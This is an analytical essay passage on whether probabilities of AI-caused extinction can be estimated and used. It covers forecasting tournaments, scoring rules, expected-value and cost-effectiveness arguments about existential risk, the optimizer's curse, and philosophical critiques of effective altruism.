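Forecasting tournaments commonly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared error that Friedman and colleagues used, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. A forecast of 90% scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the event happens and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% scores minus infinity if the event happens.

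In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an event's true probability is 0.1%, G reports 1%, which is ten times too high. On average, F's Brier score for such an event is better than G's by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, and F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.0067.

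Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and F and G agree on all the others. Averaged over every event, F's advantage shrinks to about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score. Luck affects both scores much more, and its effect on an average falls only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing that F is better would therefore take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic exaggeration of rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

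That conclusion is too strong. The totals are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%, and a tournament could consist entirely of such questions. Over 1,000 of them, G's forecasts imply that ten events will happen and F's imply about five, and the actual number would usually be closer to F's.

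Such a test would still take a large tournament, and smaller risks would require more questions. To cast serious doubt on a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is far lower, an examiner would need about 30,000 independent questions where the event didn't happen. Passing the test would show skill with rare events in general but not with extinction by AI, so the objection about aliens still applies.

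Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters who are unsure to lean towards the high end of their range. They state more exactly in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. Reporting the average doesn't exaggerate the risk. If a bag is equally likely to contain no red balls or 10% red balls, the chance of drawing a red ball is 5%.

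### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to get careful numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about events as far off as 2100 could not be checked in time, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

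The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates above 1%, and another quarter gave estimates so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish them from zero on the published graph. The superforecasters' median for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity was 2.13%. Samotsvety, the team whose record Scott Alexander cites in defending subjective probabilities, had given misaligned AI a 25% chance of taking over by 2100. Differences in definition are unlikely to explain the whole gap between these figures, though in principle they could, since a takeover need not kill anyone.

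Months of discussion with money at stake changed few minds. In a follow-up study in 2023, the institute brought together a group that gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100 and a group that gave it 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. Narayanan and Kapoor take the participants' reluctance to change their minds as a sign that there is little evidence to persuade anyone, and they attribute much of the disagreement to different worldviews. Both groups may instead have had good reasons and weighed them differently, but an outsider would still have no way to choose between 20% and 0.12%.

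### What later results revealed about skill

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of AI models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

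| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public. Individually, however, they were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

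These results count against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. They wrote that anyone who insists on using the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, because training in forecasting usually matters more than knowledge of the subject. On the AI questions, the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Their general point still holds, because participants with better short-run scores did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so a good record so far doesn't help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

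LEAP's forecasters also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that AI solved one in September 2026. The experts had allowed fifteen years for something that took about one, although the event doesn't refute a 60% forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a feat of this kind.

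Todd, a LEAP panelist, also scored forecasts of AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. Forecasts over a single year can also be reasonably good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that most predictions for that year's benchmarks were not far off, except on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

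Narayanan and Kapoor had suspected the opposite error, that estimates of the risk are probably too high. They argued that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and that many forecasters come from the effective altruist circles that worry most about extinction. The later results don't directly test this, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and overestimate how dangerous it will be. But LEAP's experts think a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely if progress is rapid, so people who expected slow progress had a reason to raise their estimates of the risk.

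Panelists have at least raised their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from 2025 and 2026 about AI's place in history by 2040. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved further, with their most common answer changing from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The same survey asked what 80% time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

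AI models are now among the best forecasters. The institute's automated dashboard takes the median forecast of four leading models. On September 10, 2026, it gave a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, three times the human experts' figure. The four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that such systems equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds. Automated estimates are cheaper and more up to date, but skill at ordinary questions may not extend to unprecedented ones.

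### Acting without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these p(doom) estimates, especially to justify restrictions on AI development, though they accept that better evidence could change their view. They largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to forecasts of extinction as academic work or as a help to private decisions. They would rather see forecasts of measurable milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs. Forecasters seem to have struggled with many milestones since then too, but anyone can check those forecasts and learn from the errors.

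Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The authors also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim that requires some estimate of the risk both with and without restrictions.

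Doing nothing can also imply a probability. Suppose a rule would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The rule is worth its price if the risk is above 0.2%, because 0.002 × 0.5 × $100 trillion = $100 billion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk is below 0.2%, even if no official has estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government may have reasons other than cost to refuse. They hold that a state may not limit people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. The disagreement is then about whether that burden should be as heavy when waiting for proof could allow a disaster.

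Narayanan and Kapoor propose dropping the numbers and speaking plainly, but plain words can hide disagreement, as one of their examples illustrates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. They offer the story as evidence that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But if Khan had said only "I'm an optimist", nobody would have noticed the disagreement. Friedman and colleagues found the same weakness in words when they studied forecasts of world politics.

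Even an accurate p(doom) would leave out much of what a government needs to know. Harford describes a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. A perfect forecast would still have left the company unprepared for laptops. Likewise, a government that believed the risk was 10% would not know whether to worry more about cyberattacks or about losing control of a superintelligent system, or how much any particular rule would reduce the danger.

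## Expected value, cost-effectiveness and moral worth

A donor who wants to compare protection against extinction with other causes needs to know how much risk a dollar removes and how much would be lost if humanity died out. A cost-effectiveness estimate multiplies the two. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, gives an extreme example in order to dispute it:

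2.17 × 10⁻¹³ × 1.40 × 10⁵² = 3.04 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar

The first number is the reduction in risk per dollar. Grilo collected several opinions on how much a grant must reduce existential risk per dollar to be worth making, took the median, and assumed the same people would have given similar figures for extinction. At that rate, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% costs about $460 million. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) very roughly estimates that the same reduction would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year.

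The second number is the expected number of future lives. Grilo took a lowest estimate of 10²³, meant for "an extremely conservative reader", and a highest of 10⁵⁴, for a future in which digital people use all the resources of the reachable universe. Grilo then treated every power of ten in between as equally likely and calculated the mean. About 90% of that mean comes from the highest power of ten, which has a probability of 3%. The mean is about 40 trillion times the median, which is about 3 × 10³⁸.

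Ordinary doubts about the cost of reducing risk cannot offset a number like 10⁵². If Grilo's reduction per dollar were a trillion trillion times too high, a dollar would still save 3 × 10¹⁵ lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made this style of argument famous, wrote that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Grilo points out that Bostrom's own inputs give 10²¹ times as much, not 10¹¹, but this error of a factor of ten billion made no difference to the argument.

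Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm N people by magic if the victim refuses. However small the victim's credence in the threat, the stranger can name a larger N, and unless the credence shrinks as fast as N grows, expected value eventually favors paying. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance considers the danger itself far more likely than the victim considers the threat. But one donation may change that probability by only a tiny amount, and the donation's expected value then depends mostly on the size of the future.

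Grilo's own objection is that preventing extinction in the near future may not make an astronomically good future more likely. A measure that delays the last person's death from 2049 to 2050 has worked, but it has added almost nothing. One commenter answered that medical care at birth takes up about a millionth of a lifetime but can still add decades to it. Grilo accepted that removing a 1% risk of the universe suddenly ending would be astronomically valuable, but thought it practically impossible. Much of their disagreement is about whether the coming decades are, like infancy, a dangerous period after which humanity would be fairly safe.

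### Thorstad's three corrections

Bostrom also offered a version he considered conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ seems to be worth 10⁸ lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this risk is cumulative, covering ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − r)^10,000,000. For this probability to reach even 10⁻⁸, r must fall to about 1.8 in a million, while many who make these arguments put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. The apparently tiny reduction would require every century to be about 100,000 times safer than their estimates for this one, and people today have little control over distant centuries.

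The next correction concerns background risk, the danger from everything a measure doesn't address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live for a million years, or 10¹⁶ years of life. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the top of their range, the programme saves 0.02 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹² years of life, at a cost of 12.5 cents per year.

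Thorstad then adds the other dangers. If the total risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect only 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more centuries, not 10,000, and the cost rises to $50 per year of life. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250, more than the roughly $100 that Thorstad derives from the best global health charities. This is a problem for pessimists, because removing one threat achieves less when the others are more dangerous.

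The last correction concerns the number of future people. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, pictured them as five million stick figures, each representing ten billion lives. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and demographers cited by Thorstad project only two or three such figures, or 20 to 30 billion lives, if women average 1.66 children. Alexandrie and Eden use similar models in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*. They think many measures against global catastrophes would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they question whether preventing extinction deserves special priority over preventing smaller disasters.

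Thorstad objects that the calculations leave out terms, not that they use mathematics. He keeps the method of expected value and the assumption that a world with more happy lives is better.

The main reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, perhaps because people settle other planets or because advanced AI makes them safer. One philosopher argued in a blog post that Thorstad had shown only that the hypothesis was unproven but treated it as irrelevant, even though a 1% credence in it would be enough to support work on existential risk. For example, if risk drops to almost nothing after this century, the biosecurity programme again saves 2 × 10¹² years of life. A donor who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, and Thorstad's constant 20% risk the other 99%, should expect to pay about $12 per year of life.

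Thorstad answered that even a 1% credence needs justification, and that a strong and implausible claim needs extensive argument before anyone gives it that much. The philosopher replied that the 1% was only an illustration and that reasonable people differ about what is implausible. On these figures, the programme beats the $100 benchmark if the hypothesis has more than about a 1 in 1,300 (0.08%) chance of being true, so the two sides disagree about whether the credence should be above or below that threshold.

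### The optimizer's curse

Even a calculation that includes every relevant term tends to overstate the value of the option it ranks highest. Suppose ten charities each do 100 units of good, and an evaluator's estimates are unbiased but have a standard error of 50. The highest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the top estimate averages 100 + 1.54 × 50 = 177. A donor who relies on that estimate will, on average, expect 77 more units of good than the charity does. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

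*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) includes a short proof that the curse is general. The winner, meaning the option with the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option, which averages zero. The effect shrinks when the options differ greatly in value or when their estimates share errors.

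Choosing the charity with the highest estimated cost-effectiveness also favors the charities people know least about. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated thirty charities, half of them "speculative". The estimates for the speculative charities had errors four times as large as the rest, but those charities were no better on average. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it usually wasn't the best one. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate.

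titotal, the physicist who criticized the AI 2027 growth curve, then applied the idea to lists of threats to humanity. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, imagines a researcher who examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities start at one in ten million and follow a power law, so that threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times rarer. Each estimate is wrong by a random factor, and lands within two powers of ten of the truth about 68% of the time. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000 times. In one run the researcher believed that the worst threat had a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, when the true figure was 0.00002%.

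Most of this result follows from two of the assumptions, the number of threats and the size of the errors. The largest of 100 normal errors averages 2.5 standard deviations. If each standard deviation is two powers of ten, the largest overestimate is typically about five powers of ten, or a factor of 100,000. With ten threats it is 1.54 × 2, or about three powers of ten, which matches the factor of roughly 1,000 in titotal's simulation. With ten threats and errors half as wide, the typical overestimate could not exceed a factor of about 35.

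A commenter objected that titotal had made the errors too large and the real differences between threats too small. The second complaint is serious because a threat with a true probability of 1% or more appears in only about one run in a thousand, so the simulation practically rules out large risks before the researcher estimates anything. titotal reran the simulation with more varied threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still over 100 times. The extent of disagreement among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament suggests errors closer to one order of magnitude than two, although it would not reveal a mistake they all shared.

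Many people also came to worry about AI through particular arguments, not by ranking a hundred dangers. titotal replies that the rest of us hear about AI, and not supervolcanoes, because somebody once ranked it highly. That is a good reason to suspect that famous risks are overestimated, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be. titotal concedes that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than 50,000, but still wants people to work against these threats.

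### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate applied this instinct in its rankings by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

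For charities, the evaluator starts with a prior, meaning a belief about how much good such projects usually do, and takes a weighted average of the prior and the new estimate. If both are normally distributed, the estimate gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + (σₑ/σₜ)²)

where σₑ is the typical error of the estimate and σₜ is how much projects really vary. In titotal's simulation of charities, the prior was zero lives saved and σₜ was 100. An estimate of 250 lives with an error of 50 shrinks to 200, and the same estimate with an error of 200 shrinks to 50.

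Karnofsky used this rule to dismiss Pascal's mugger. Suppose the prior is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error that is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). It is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so a more extravagant threat deserves less attention. The result depends heavily on the normal prior, which makes extreme values almost impossible. A prior that allowed for rare but enormous effects would shrink large claims much less.

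Choosing a prior is a judgement too, as Karnofsky admits. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or a hundred, and its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. For a deworming charity, the prior could be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody has those figures. Forecasters have the same difficulty finding a reference class for AI catastrophe. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that correcting estimates with a prior is often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood.

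GiveWell makes some adjustments of this kind. Its case for deworming relied mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment, which found surprisingly large effects on income, so its staff multiplied the effect by 0.13. titotal found no comparable discount in published estimates of existential risk, for which there are no experiments.

### Mathematical authority and economism

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the movement had rightly rejected emotional and religious authority in charity but had then submitted to "mathematical authority". The critic wrote that its members treated credences as data, like the results of medical trials. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had supposed that $1 billion of grants could lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and that 10¹⁵ people were still to come. On those assumptions, a gift of $10,000 would save 100,000 lives. If the true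 reduction is a hundred times smaller, saving a life still costs only $10, against about $5,000 for bed nets that prevent malaria. The critic concluded that nobody can refute such a claim, because its defenders can always assume more future people.

Thorstad's corrections are evidence that people can refute the estimate. The size of the future depends on the level of risk and on birth rates, and people can dispute the assumptions about both. The critic has a stronger objection to how readers use the results. A figure of $10 per life looks like the same kind of estimate as $5,000 per life, although trials and surveys support only the second. The critic also worried that people who aim at effects a thousand years away will never find out whether they were wrong.

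An essay entered in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism called the movement's outlook "economism", the over-extension of ideas from mainstream economics. Its main technical objection is that expected value averages over possible outcomes at one moment, while people live through a sequence of outcomes. For example, a bet that raises your wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40% with equal probability gains 5% on average. But one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had, and 100 rounds with equal wins and losses leave you with about half a percent.

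This shows that maximizing expected money can ruin someone. It doesn't refute expected utility, because a person whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would decline the bet. When a process can end permanently, the essay advises worrying much more about annihilation than about a tiny chance of a wonderful outcome. This advice counts against calculations that depend on 10⁵² digital lives, but it supports efforts to prevent extinction.

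### Whether different goods share a scale

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the philosopher Alice Crary rejects the moral theory behind effective altruists' calculations. On Crary's account, effective altruists try to judge the world from no particular point of view and rank actions by the value of their consequences. Crary holds that people can recognize what matters only through a developed moral sensitivity to their circumstances. On this view, the right response is sometimes to improve other people's welfare and sometimes to give someone what they are owed, even if another action would produce more total welfare. Benevolence is then one moral aim among others and cannot be the standard for judging them, and there is no such thing as "the most good" to calculate.

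Crary also discusses a more familiar criticism, that effective altruists favor whatever is easy to measure. Of eight farmed-animal groups that Animal Charity Evaluators recommended in 2019, six worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming and only two on replacing it. The evaluator explained that it had more confidence in its assessments of short-term effects. Defenders can accept this criticism and look for better ways to measure political change, but no improvement in measurement would answer Crary's larger claim.

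Critics often confuse values that are hard to measure with values that are incommensurable. If a value is hard to measure, there is an answer that nobody has found yet, such as how many years of healthy life a campaign will add. If two values are incommensurable, no exchange rate between them exists, even when every fact is known. The donor discussed earlier can't choose between preventing ten deaths and preventing a hundred cases of blindness. If the two options were exactly equal, preventing one more case of blindness would settle the choice. If the donor still can't choose, the options were not equal, and perhaps no common scale applies. But a donor who was merely unsure of the exchange rate would hesitate in the same way, so hesitation alone can't establish incommensurability. Denying that a common scale exists can be as hasty as Edgeworth's assumption that it does.

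The philosopher who defended the time of perils has also argued that people can use numbers in ethics without following a formula wherever it leads. On this view, critics wrongly assume that the only alternative is to keep arithmetic out of ethics. A sensible person would distrust a calculation that recommends theft, as they would a proof that 1 = 0, but would still notice that training one guide dog costs $50,000 while an operation for trachoma, an eye infection, can save someone's sight for $50. The philosopher asks critics to name a method of choosing that they expect to have better results. Crary would reject this question because it judges methods by their results, but it is a fair question for the many people who give money to help others.

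Budgets force trade-offs in any case. A health ministry might have one department that gives up preventing 20 cases of blindness to prevent one death, and another that gives up preventing one death to prevent five cases of blindness. If each department reversed one such choice, the ministry would prevent the same number of deaths and 15 more cases of blindness. Officials can see that this is better without believing that sight and life are the same kind of good. They only need to trade blindness against death at roughly the same rate in both departments, unless a difference between the patients justifies separate rates.

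The rate matters far more in calculations about extinction. Grilo counts every life that never begins as a loss equal to a death, but many philosophers deny that failing to create happy people is a loss. A donor who counts only the eight billion people now alive must divide Grilo's result by about 10⁴², which gives a cost of roughly $580 per life. That is still cheaper than bed nets, but it depends on Grilo's figure for how much risk a dollar removes. With the AI Impacts range, and assuming that one year's spending is enough, the cost is between $1,400 and $4.4 million per life.
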